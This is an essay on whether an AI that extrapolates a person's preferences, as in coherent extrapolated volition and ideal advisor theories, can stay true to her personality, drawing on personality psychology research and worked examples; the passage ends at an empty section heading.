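# Whether an AI's extrapolation of a person's preferences can stay true to that person's personality

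## What it means to extrapolate a person's preferences

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what she would want under changed conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. People do this for one another daily. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. A helper might bring the lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it if he had known what was there. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them), uses this example as its simplest case. The helper has a rough model of the friend's mind, changes one piece of information in it, and infers what he would then ask for.

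An AI system acting for someone could do the same with much larger changes. It could model her as she would be if she knew every relevant fact, or had reflected for decades, and serve the wishes she would have then instead of the ones she voices now. The person as she is now is the *present self*, and the modelled version is the *extrapolated self*. The larger the change between them, the less anyone can assume that they share a *personality*, meaning a person's lasting patterns of feeling, thinking and acting, as psychologists measure them.

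### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example about a man, Fred, and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

A *preference* is wanting one thing more than another. Fred has at least two: he would rather have a diamond than none, and he would rather have box A than box B because he guesses that the diamond is in box A. His *decision* is what he picks, box A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's usage, is the sense in which he wants box B even while he asks for box A. His *extrapolated volition* is what his extrapolated self would wish for.

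Yudkowsky gives four explanations for why handing Fred box A fails to help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and picked A only because he thought it was that box. And he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four explanations give the same answer about the boxes, but they rely on different versions of Fred. The actual Fred feels the disappointment and the regret a little later, and he already wishes for whichever box holds the diamond. Only the last explanation needs an imaginary Fred, who knows something the real Fred doesn't, and extrapolation generalises that explanation. Yudkowsky observes that when the imaginary Fred differs by a single fact, people skip the intervening step and just say that Fred wants box B.

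Yudkowsky then gives Fred a harder question: what should the code of a friendly AI look like? Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. To answer, he would have to learn whole disciplines, acquire new skills, settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Even a crash course would take years. Today's Fred already has some relevant wishes; for example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips. But Yudkowsky asks, without answering, whether today's Fred would recognise any of the future Freds who had learned so much and discarded so many of the beliefs he grew up with.

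### What each change could do to character

In principle, Yudkowsky's AI starts with a detailed model of a person's mind, upgrades it, and examines the resulting opinions. The upgrades could include adding new knowledge, giving her a year to sit and think, or letting her grow up for fifty more years. He summarizes the extrapolated self as who she would be if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wished to be, and had grown up further together with others.

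The diamond example is a case of knowing more. A single fact rarely changes a person's character. For example, someone who learns how seldom aircraft crash may stop fearing flights but go on worrying about everything else. Large amounts of knowledge, though, do affect attitudes. If a suspicious woman found out what everyone around her really thought, she would either lose her grounds for suspicion or gain excellent ones, and in neither case is it obvious that her old wariness would continue as before. The amount of knowledge assumed has also grown since 2004. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* has people knowing everything that the AI knows. Nobody has met a mind that knows so much, so experience offers little help in predicting its temperament.

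Thinking faster seems less likely to change a person's personality, but it can still keep some traits from showing. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The goal stays the same and only the method improves. However, he also uses "thinking faster" to cover thinking *smarter*, with more neurons or more computing power. Extra time to think also removes the conditions under which some traits show. An impulsive man who has a week to consider every reply will stop replying impulsively. Whether he has lost the trait or only lacks occasions to show it depends on how one defines a trait.

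Extrapolating what a person would want if they were more the person they wished to be means changing their character directly, so the change in personality is intended rather than a side effect.

Growing up further with others probably changes a person the most, at least when the extrapolation concerns a single individual. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, so the model has to include other people and their effects on you. He also allows the extrapolation to leave out influences that are not worth having, such as the most appealing trash-talk television show. Fred would turn out differently after fifty years among patient companions than after fifty years among quarrelsome ones, so whoever selects the company partly decides who he becomes.

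Arbital's later account of the individual case has three directions instead: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more reflectivity, meaning greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. Its example of self-knowledge is a campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed and believes his motive is pure goodness. He would change his mind if he could see a printout of his own emotions and notice the bitterness in it. Self-control is the more awkward addition, because giving a hot-tempered man much more of it would change more than what he knows. The entry concedes that it also raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others.

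Only some changes to a mind count as extrapolation. If a pill would make you want to kill people, the wishes you would have after taking it are not evidence of what you really want now. The same is true of the opinions you would form after staring at a spiral pattern that scrambles human brains. Extrapolation therefore needs a way to separate changes that improve a person's judgement from those that merely alter it, and on both accounts this starts from the person's own present standards. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as a climb that has to start in the foothills of the current self, because the volition at the top cannot reach down and lift it.

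He applies the same principle to personality. The extrapolation should consider only the desires and aspects of a person's personality that the person would want it to consider, and this check comes before any question about what the extrapolated self wants. The proposal therefore gives personality no special protection, and Fred's shyness is included only if Fred would want it to be.

### Spread, muddle and distance

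Yudkowsky offers three quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation, and warns that they are ad hoc.

*Spread* is the extent to which the extrapolated wish is unpredictable. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that no one can compute today. Character greatly affects spread, because a person who hasn't settled what sort of person to become carries that uncertainty into hundreds of other choices. A change in character can also reduce spread. For example, you might be unable to decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, while a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. This is slightly alarming, because the prediction became firmer when the person being predicted became someone else.

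*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Fred would be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, yet was indignant when he found box A empty. A related example on Arbital is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One can still help this person, for instance by offering all three toppings, or by leaving the toppings alone and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned. The second option has some merit when personality is at stake, because some people are ambivalent all their lives, and an extrapolation that resolved every contradiction in them would remove part of what they are like.

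*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present self, together with how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero. A wish is at short distance if the present self would readily agree with it once she heard the explanation, as Fred would on hearing where the diamond is. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. An example is a person bent on revenge against the Capulet family who could be dissuaded only by a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. At long distance, the wish is incomprehensible to her. Yudkowsky imagines remote future selves who attach enormous value to cheesecake for no reason that anyone now could follow. He would let such selves forbid things more readily than command them.

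Distance does not measure how much character the extrapolation has lost. A woman's extrapolated self might hold a view about physics that takes ten years of study to follow, and be exactly as warm and stubborn as she is today. A shy man may agree at once that he would enjoy parties if he were outgoing, though the outgoing man would have a considerably different character. Yudkowsky remarks that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would probably regard predictable regret after such a modification as a short-distance matter, much like Fred's regret about the box. If so, the distance depends on what people are used to, and could shrink while the change of character stayed just as large.

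### From humanity to one person

Yudkowsky meant the proposal for humankind as a whole. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act where they agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but there is no such agreement about pizza toppings. He chose not to start from individual volitions because a collective process can later hand decisions to individuals, whereas a process built on individuals could never revise the rules by which they interact. In the collective version, the fine detail of a single mind may be too unpredictable to extrapolate, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or may not agree with enough of humanity to matter. Personality is largely made of such detail, so the collective version can lose most of it and still work as intended, but an AI that acts for one person can't. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, notes that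 people often use the proposal's name for the wishes of one idealised person, with no reference to building an AI for humanity. The loss of character becomes a problem in that use.

### The same person, or a person of the same character

"Would she still be the same person?" can be a question about numerical identity or about character. *Numerical identity* is being one and the same individual over time, however much one's character changes. Sameness of character is resemblance in what a person is like. Everyday speech does not distinguish them. *One—But Not the Same*, a philosophical paper on the phrase "same person", discusses a question about a man back from war that a philosopher may intend to be about numerical identity, but that people without the specialised vocabulary may not understand that way.

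In *The Constitution of Selves* (2018, first published in 1996), the philosopher Schechtman distinguishes two questions a person might mean by "Who am I?" An amnesia victim wants to know which individual in the world's history she is. Schechtman calls this the question of re-identification, the question of what makes a person at one time the same individual as a person at another. A confused adolescent already knows which individual she is. Hers is the question of characterisation, the question of which beliefs, values, desires and other features make someone the person she is. A person's *central concerns*, the values, commitments and attitudes that make her the particular person she is, belong to the question of characterisation.

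Numerical identity is a weak guarantee that an extrapolation will stay true to someone's personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the psychological view of identity as by far the most popular until quite recently. On this view, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and similarities of character connect them, and connect no one else to the earlier person. Each link has to be strong, but the two ends can have very little in common, so an old woman can be the same person as a girl whose opinions and temper she no longer shares. Fifty years of modelled growth could form such a chain. On the rival biological view, identity depends on the continuity of a living organism, and character plays no part.

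Re-identification is also of little help here for a simpler reason. Anyone who asks what Fred would want if he knew more has already specified that the better-informed man is Fred. That specification may stop making sense if the changes are drastic enough, but well before that point the extrapolated self can be Fred by anyone's standard and still be nothing like him in personality.

Bayne (2000), in a review of Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves*, wrote that he could not find an interpretation of the characterisation question that fully satisfied him. The question seems to concern the difference between what someone does in a fit of rage or under hypnosis and what she does when she is herself. Yet Schechtman appears to grant that Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, could live her whole life denying her identity. Bayne objects that if every act of a life can be out of character,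 it is no longer clear what the character is. This matters for extrapolation because an AI that claimed to have found the true Fred underneath everything Fred has ever said and done could justify almost any result.

Schechtman herself answers that a trait or action belongs to a person if it fits correctly into the story they use to make sense of their life. In an interview, niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she adds that moral selfhood, roughly the capacity to understand oneself as continuing over time and to answer for what one does, comes in degrees, unlike numerical identity. Likeness of character surely comes in degrees too. An extrapolated self may keep most or some of a person's personality, and there need be no point at which it stops being that person and becomes someone else.

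### Three tests of faithfulness

What, then, would it take for an extrapolation to be consistent with someone's personality? The phrase can mean at least three things.

According to the *likeness test*, an extrapolation is faithful if the extrapolated self still has the person's personality. Applying the test means comparing the two selves while setting aside what either of them wants.

According to the *acceptance test*, an extrapolation is faithful if the present self would agree with its result once someone had explained it. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers, which is that they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky does not impose the same limit on an AI, for which he thinks different precautions apply.

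According to the *advice test*, an extrapolation is faithful if it yields what the person's extrapolated self would want for her present self as she is. Similar theories in philosophy define a person's good by what she would desire if fully informed.

In the box example, all three tests favour box B. The Fred who knows about the diamond has Fred's personality, the real Fred would agree as soon as he heard about it, and the informed Fred would want the real one to have it. The example is persuasive largely because the tests agree, but their agreement also means it can't settle anything about personality.

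Mara, by contrast, is timid. She translates documents at home, and an agency offers her work interpreting live at conferences. She plans to refuse, partly because she wrongly believes that most beginners freeze and lose the job, and partly because she hates being watched, which is just how she is. An AI that handles her correspondence models what she would be like if she knew how beginners actually fare and had had several years to think and practise. The Mara it models is bold, and would take the job and enjoy the audience.

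The extrapolation fails the likeness test because Mara's timidity is gone. To pass, the AI should correct her false belief and leave her temperament alone. The resulting Mara knows that she would probably manage, but she still hates being watched and turns the offer down. Now suppose the AI explains the bold Mara's reasoning to the real Mara, who sees her mistake about the beginners and agrees that she ought to go. The extrapolation passes the acceptance test, and the AI accepts the job. But the AI could also ask its model what the bold Mara would want for the timid one, who will actually be in the booth on Monday. The bold Mara might well suggest a one-day trial at a small meeting instead of accepting or declining the offer.

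So the answer is to refuse, to accept or to try it for a day, depending on the test, even though nobody in the story is wrong about the facts by the end. Small changes to the case would change the answers again. If Mara listened to the whole explanation and still said no, the acceptance test would support refusal. The result also depends heavily on how much explanation the test allows. A sentence about failure rates leaves her as she was, but if the explanation takes three years of argument, the woman who finally agrees is no longer quite the present self whose agreement was supposed to count. Timid people may also say yes to end the conversation.

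The advice test avoids that problem because it doesn't require Mara's consent, but it does require a reason to listen to the adviser. A well-informed stranger who wished Mara well might recommend the same trial day. If the bold Mara has kept nothing of the timid Mara's character, it is hard to say why her recommendation should have more authority than the stranger's.

The likeness test can be too protective if Mara's timidity was only a by-product of her false belief about beginners. Applying the test also requires first deciding whether her timidity is how often she avoids an audience, what she feels in front of one, or something she cares about that an audience threatens.

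## How personality could be defined precisely enough to preserve

An AI can hold a person's personality fixed only if someone has specified what to hold fixed, in a form the AI can compute. Mara's timidity might be described as a low score on a sociability questionnaire, a tendency to go quiet in front of an audience but not among friends, a preference for security over excitement, or a story she tells about her life in which she stayed in the background. Psychologists have developed all four kinds of description. They yield different mathematical objects, and an extrapolation can leave one unchanged while changing another a great deal.

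### Scores on five traits

A *trait* is a lasting tendency within a personality, such as shyness. The most widely used scheme, the *Big Five*, has five broad traits and grew out of the idea that everyday language already has words for the ways people differ. *The Relationship between Economic Preferences and Psychological Personality Measures* (Becker, Deckers and colleagues, 2012) takes its definitions of the five from a psychological dictionary. *Openness* is the tendency to be open to new aesthetic, cultural and intellectual experiences. *Conscientiousness* is the tendency to be organised, responsible and hardworking. *Extraversion* is directing one's interests and energies towards the outer world of people and things, and includes being outgoing. *Agreeableness* is the tendency to be cooperative and unselfish. *Neuroticism* is chronic emotional instability and proneness to distress.

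Psychologists usually measure these traits by asking people how well various statements describe them. One common questionnaire has 60 items, and a short version has 15. The result is a list of five numbers, usually standardised so that 0 is the average of some comparison group and 1 is one standard deviation above it. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average.) Such a profile is easy to give to a language model, and researchers have had models act them out.

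If $x_i$ is the present self's score on trait $i$, $y_i$ is the extrapolated self's score, and $w_i$ is a weight for how much that trait matters, a natural measure of the change is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

This is unrelated to Yudkowsky's distance, which concerns how hard a wish is to explain.

Suppose an AI has two candidate extrapolations of the same woman. One is a standard deviation more extraverted than she is, the other is a standard deviation less agreeable, and neither differs from her in any other trait. If every trait has a weight of 1, both candidates are at a distance of 1 from her. Raising the weight of agreeableness to 3 leaves the more extraverted candidate at 1 but moves the less agreeable one to √3, or about 1.73. An AI with a distance limit of 1.5 would then accept only the more extraverted candidate, whereas with equal weights it would have accepted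 either.

Questionnaires about her traits don't supply the weights. She could choose them herself, or the AI's designers could base them on evidence about which traits people treat as essential to who someone is. Setting all the weights to 1 is also a choice, even though it looks neutral.

### How far a profile moves in an ordinary life

The limit of 1.5 was arbitrary. A less arbitrary one could be based on how much people's scores change anyway. Psychologists often report *rank-order stability*, the correlation between a group's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position, and 0 if the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

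*Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) pooled 189 sets of longitudinal data, covering 178,503 people, on rank-order stability, which is how consistently people keep their position on a trait relative to others. Stability increased through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of further increase after 25. Narrow traits were less stable than broad ones. An AI's designers should therefore expect more of a personality to change in the ordinary course of life if they define it by narrower traits.

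In *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and found correlations between 0.66 and 0.80 between earlier and later trait scores. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in adolescence and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for measurement error.

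These correlations can be converted into distances. When scores are standardised at both times, the average squared change on a trait is $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation. Atherton and colleagues' figures therefore imply a typical change of about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations per trait, and a distance of roughly 1.4 to 1.8 across all five traits, weighted equally. Two strangers picked at random from the same group would typically be about 3.2 apart. If all five traits had the corrected 50-year correlation of 0.31, a typical person of sixty-six would be about 2.6 from her own adolescent self, which is not much closer than a stranger.

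So a limit of 1.5 would reject much of the change people undergo between forty and fifty-two. If modelled growth resembles real growth, it would also reject most of the extrapolations in which Yudkowsky's AI lets someone grow up for fifty more years. Raising the limit to 2.6 would let those pass, but it would also let many strangers pass. The 50-year figure starts from adolescence, so it shows more change than it would for a woman who is already thirty.

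Some of the apparent change is noise in the questionnaires. Becker and colleagues found that when a group of students filled in both the 60-item and 15-item versions, their two openness scores correlated at 0.48 and their conscientiousness scores at 0.71. A correlation of 0.48 means that switching versions typically shifts a person's openness score by about one standard deviation, even if her personality hasn't changed. A distance of 1 between two models of Mara means little unless both profiles came from the same version of the questionnaire and someone has estimated its error.

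Rank-order stability also does not measure changes that everyone shares. Bleidorn and colleagues found, in 276 data sets with 242,542 people, that average scores shift towards greater maturity as people age, with a consistent rise in emotional stability. If everyone became calmer by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though everyone had changed. This is one reason *Sixteen going on sixty-six* uses four methods: rank order, average level, change within each individual, and the shape of each person's profile. The likeness test should compare a person with their own earlier level, so that a hot-tempered man who has mellowed counts as changed even if everyone his age has mellowed too.

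### What she does, and in which situations

Trait scores average a person's behaviour over situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that this discards part of what makes someone recognisable. They compare it with studying only the climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who recorded nothing else would never understand the weather. They instead describe a person by a set of *if-then* patterns, such as "if an adult warns him, he becomes verbally aggressive; if another child is friendly, he doesn't."

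Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and the descriptions often included conditions such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They then observed each child for an average of 167 hours, recording behaviour in five kinds of situation: a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, an adult imposed a time out, a peer made friendly contact, or an adult gave praise. They scored each child's behaviour relative to what was normal in that situation, then compared the child's profiles from two separate sets of occasions. If the variation were noise, the average correlation between the two profiles should be zero.

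One child, Child 9, was more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression when warned by an adult, but below the norm when a peer was friendly. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, and Child 28's at 0.49. Mischel and Shoda present these two children as illustrations, so the correlations are not averages. They do suggest that some children's patterns are more stable than others', and so that no single limit on change suits everyone.

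The formal object here is a conditional distribution: for each situation $s$, the probability $P(b\mid s)$ of each behaviour $b$. If $Q$ is the extrapolated self's distribution, one measure of the difference is

$$D(P,Q)=\sum_s w_s\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b \left|P(b\mid s)-Q(b\mid s)\right|$$

where the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. The result is 0 if the two selves behave alike in every situation that has weight, and 1 if they never do the same thing.

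For example, Mara speaks up on 80% of occasions with friends and 10% of occasions in front of an audience. An extrapolated Mara speaks up on 45% of occasions in both situations. If the two situations are equally common, both versions of Mara speak up 45% of the time overall, so they would get the same score for average talkativeness. But their probabilities of speaking up differ by 0.35 in each situation, so $D$ is 0.35. Her friends would notice that she was quieter, and a conference organiser would notice that she spoke up more.

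Weighting situations by how often they occur, though it seems natural, can hide important changes in how a person acts in rare situations. Suppose a man has always stood by his friends under threat, and his extrapolated self would betray them every time. If threats make up one in a thousand of the situations he faces, this adds 0.001 to the distance between him and his extrapolated self, far less than a slight change in his everyday behavior would add.

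In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) propose describing a trait as a *density distribution of states*, which records how often someone acts at each level of, say, extraversion from moment to moment. An extravert acts in very extraverted ways more often than other people do, but may still spend many evenings alone. A trait is unchanged when the whole distribution stays the same, including its spread as well as its average. They also give the trait an explanatory part, which covers the mechanisms that make a person react differently to different situations.

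Distinguishing these mechanisms from the frequencies they produce helps with the case of the impulsive man who gets a week to consider every reply. Suppose he snaps at people in 60% of his hurried replies and 5% of his unhurried ones, and half of his replies are hurried. Overall, he snaps about a third of the time. If he gets a week for every reply, the figure falls to 5%. His distribution of states changes drastically while his if-then pattern stays the same. An AI could confirm this by putting the modelled man under time pressure again and checking that he still snaps in about 60% of his replies.

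That check stops working if the extrapolation speeds up his mind instead of giving him more time. A ten-second deadline would then feel to him like a week. Mischel and Shoda favour defining situations by their psychological features, such as being criticised, over defining them by place and activity, such as woodworking. If the situation is "he has ten seconds", the faster man no longer snaps, so his personality has changed. If it is "he feels rushed", his pattern of snapping when rushed may be intact, though he almost never feels rushed any more. So whether the extrapolation counts as faithful depends on how someone defined the situations.

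### What she ranks highest, and how she tells her life

A third description records what people consider important rather than how they behave. Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten values, including power, universalism, tradition and hedonism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values express compatible motives and opposite values conflict. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) summarises evidence from 82 countries that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while most societies' average rankings are similar. An AI that used the average ranking to fill gaps in its knowledge of Mara would therefore lose what is distinctive about her.

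Personality is defined here as a ranking of values, and it is unchanged if the order stays the same. Schwartz's ten values form 45 pairs, so one could measure change by counting the pairs whose order has reversed. Reversing two neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle would then count as much as reversing power and universalism, which conflict, unless pairs were weighted by how strongly they conflict. The count also depends on the length of the list. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) distinguishes 19 values, which form 171 pairs, and supports the distinction with data from 6,059 people in 10 countries. A longer list can reveal reorderings among values that a shorter list combines into one.

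Of the four descriptions, a value ranking seems to me the one that comes closest to what extrapolation is meant to serve.

Defining personality as a ranking of values lets a person learn any number of facts about how to get what she values without counting as changed. But the definition leaves out temperament, since a shy woman and a boisterous one can have identical rankings. It also leaves out whom or what the values attach to, so someone can put kindness first before and after an extrapolation but direct it at entirely different people.

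The fourth description is a life story. *Narrative Identity*, a research review, defines narrative identity as a person's internalised and evolving life story, which combines a reconstructed past with an imagined future to give life some unity and purpose. The magazine article *Life's Stories* quotes the psychologist Dan McAdams and his co-author Erika Manczak, who write that such stories "do not simply reflect personality. They are personality". They then qualify this by saying that the stories are parts of personality, along with traits, goals and values.

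Researchers collect these stories and code them for themes, such as *redemption*, in which suffering leads to something good, or *agency*, in which the narrator shapes events. The formal object is thus a text, or a list of theme scores derived from it. "Unchanged" could mean that the themes persist, but not that the text stays the same, because fifty more years of life would add to the story. However, people whose stories have themes of redemption, agency and exploration tend to have better mental health and greater maturity, so an extrapolation towards a wiser self might well introduce those themes into a story that lacked them.

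Preserving personality could also mean that the extrapolated self continues the person's life story intelligibly, which is close to Schechtman's view that a trait belongs to someone if it fits her story. This condition is easy to satisfy, because people reconstruct their pasts selectively and a more intelligent self would be better at it. The bold Mara could explain that her years of quiet translation had been preparing her for the stage, and her explanation might be convincing whether or not she had kept her character.

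### What a trait score is made of

None of these descriptions separates what a person wants from what she believes or is able to do, yet extrapolation is supposed to change her beliefs and serve her wants. Almlund, Duckworth and colleagues (2011), in *Personality Psychology and Economics*, offer a way to make the separation. They interpret measured personality as something derived from an economic model of preferences, constraints and information. In a bare form, a person with underlying traits $\theta$ and information $I$ chooses the action

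$$a^*=\underset{a\in C_\theta}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{\omega}p_\theta(\omega\mid a,I)\,u_\theta(a,\omega)$$

Here $C_\theta$ is the set of actions open to her (her constraints), $\omega$ is a way things might turn out, $p_\theta$ is how likely she thinks that outcome is (her expectations), and $u_\theta$ is how much she would value it (her preferences). Traits can affect her constraints, expectations and preferences. A questionnaire records only the resulting behaviour and feelings, so people can get the same score for quite different reasons.

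Suppose Mara values staying at home at 0, interpreting successfully at 10, and freezing in the booth at −20. She believes she has a 60% chance of freezing, which makes the job worth 4 − 12 = −8 before she counts how much she hates being watched. If the real chance is 10%, the job is worth 9 − 2 = 7 before she counts that. Being watched might lower the job's value to her by 3 or by 12. In either case she refuses the job today, and she might give the same answers about avoiding audiences. Once she knows the real chance, the job is worth 4 to her in the first case, so she accepts it, and −5 in the second, so she still refuses.

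Nothing in $u_\theta$ changed for either woman. An AI that froze the trait score would stop the woman with the mild dislike from taking a job she wants by her own present standards. It would get the other woman's answer right, but only because her score happened to come from a preference.

Becker and colleagues point out that the Big Five mix preferences with abilities. Conscientiousness includes being willing to work hard, which is a preference, and being able to, which isn't. They class emotional instability as an inability. *Locus of control*, which is measured separately, is a belief about how much one controls what happens in one's life. Almlund and colleagues report that people's traits are correlated across the life cycle but that experience and investment can alter them. This may be partly because people's beliefs and skills change with experience even when their tastes don't.

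### Whether fixed traits would mean fixed wants

Becker and colleagues tested how closely trait scores correlate with preferences. They had 489 students at the University of Bonn make choices for real money. In one task, students worked through a list of choices between a lottery, with even odds of 1,000 points or nothing, and a safe amount that rose with each row. The row in which a student switched to the safe amount measured her willingness to take risks. A similar list measured patience by offering money today or a larger sum in 12 months. Other tasks measured altruism by how much students donated to charity, trust by how much they sent to an anonymous partner, *positive reciprocity* by how much they returned to someone who had trusted them, and *negative reciprocity* by how much they would pay to punish a partner who had failed to cooperate.

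With the Big Five and locus of control, this gave 36 correlations. Only 11 were larger than 0.1 in either direction, and only one slightly exceeded 0.2. The researchers also checked for curved relationships, which a correlation can miss, and found little sign of them. They then looked at two samples representative of adults in Germany: 1,012 people who did similar experiments on risk and patience, and 14,243 who described their own preferences in a survey.

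| Trait and preference | Students, experiments | Representative sample, experiments | Representative sample, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and risk taking | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Openness and risk taking | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism and risk taking | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness and patience | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness and altruism | 0.19 | not measured | 0.26 |
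| Agreeableness and negative reciprocity | −0.15 | not measured | −0.38 |

The survey correlations are mostly higher, perhaps partly because people were describing both their own personality and their own preferences. Someone who likes to think of herself as easy-going may call herself both agreeable and patient, yet choose a smaller payment today over a larger one later.

These results make it unlikely that a person's Big Five scores are enough to determine what they want. In the student sample, traits and preferences explained less than 10% of the variation in one another. So among people with identical trait scores, the standard deviation of willingness to take risks would still be about 95% of what it is among people in general. In the survey, the share explained was mostly around 15%, which leaves about 92% of the standard deviation.

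The true connection may be stronger. Noisy measures lower correlations. If both measures were only 60% reliable, an observed correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.33. Becker and colleagues also allow that narrower traits might track preferences better than the five broad ones. And these correlations come from comparing different people, whereas extrapolation changes one person, whose other characteristics might keep her preferences stable. But even perfectly measured Big Five scores wouldn't identify any particular thing a person cares about. An extrapolated Mara could keep all five of Mara's scores but have no interest in languages, her sister or the town where she lives.

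Fixing the traits is apparently not necessary in general. A man whose panic attacks stop becomes less neurotic, but he may want just what he wanted before and finally be able to pursue it. The two Maras show the same for beliefs, since correcting an expectation can make someone behave less timidly without changing her preferences. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* also offers some evidence. It followed a group of adults and a group of adolescents over time, and its main finding is the one in the title. The adults' traits were fairly stable, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.80. If traits and political attitudes do develop independently, a person's traits can change while her politics stay the same, and fixing her traits would not fix her politics. Political attitudes are only one kind of want, though, and attachments to people might behave differently.

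Agreeableness is harder to separate from wants than neuroticism is. Its definition already includes unselfishness, and in the student data it had the strongest links with preferences of any trait. A woman could hardly become much less agreeable and still care as much about other people's interests. That is a reason to give agreeableness a weight such as 3 in the distance formula, if the formula is meant to protect what she wants. If it is meant to keep her recognisable to her friends, extraversion might deserve the larger weight, because they might miss her liveliness more.

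## Whether a fully informed self still has the same character

Trait scores reveal little about what a person wants, so an AI might do better to leave her traits alone and improve only her information. According to *full-information theories* in philosophy, something is good for a person if she would want it once she fully understood her situation and her options. Gaining that understanding seems to change nothing about her except what she knows. But in *Preferences*, a dissertation outline on these theories and machine superintelligence, Vallinder asks in what sense a person's fully informed preferences are the same as the ones she held before.

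*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post comparing ideal advisor theories with Yudkowsky's proposal as applied to one person, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 he considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Versions of this view differ in how much the man must know. Murphy (1999) points out in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that Sidgwick and Peter Railton require full information, while Richard Brandt requires only "established facts".

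In Brandt's *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly and vividly confronts her desires with the relevant facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new post after such therapy. The method supplies only facts, but people usually enter therapy to change.

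### Lonnie and his adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an actual person, A, and gives him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. The result is A+. The obvious next step would be to say that whatever A+ wants is good for A. Railton instead asks what A+ would want A to want, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's condition and circumstances. Roughly,

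$$X \text{ is good for } A \iff A^{+} \text{ would want } A \text{ to want } X$$

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and doesn't know it. Milk would upset his stomach further, while clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, including how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. He might well conclude that, in Lonnie's place, he would want to want them.

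Railton has Lonnie-Plus advise Lonnie because the two have different needs. A fully informed person (A+) presumably wants no more information for himself, since there is none left to get, but he might want his actual self (A) to find some. In the LessWrong post's simpler example, looking up session times may be good for someone who wants to see a film, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look.

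This arrangement also gives personality a place in the theory. Lonnie-Plus doesn't have to share Lonnie's tastes, because he considers them as facts about Lonnie. On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his circumstances, his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. Likewise, an adviser who wasn't shy could take a shy person's shyness into account.

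How much weight the adviser gave to that shyness would still depend on what he cared about. Railton concedes in a footnote that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside completely. He compares this to a measurement problem, since giving someone the knowledge may disturb the interests one hoped to observe. He treats it as a reason for caution rather than scepticism. That seems right for a dehydrated tourist, who has one fact to learn, but it is less reassuring if the adviser has to know what it would be like to live quite differently.

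### From correcting a belief to replacing a temperament

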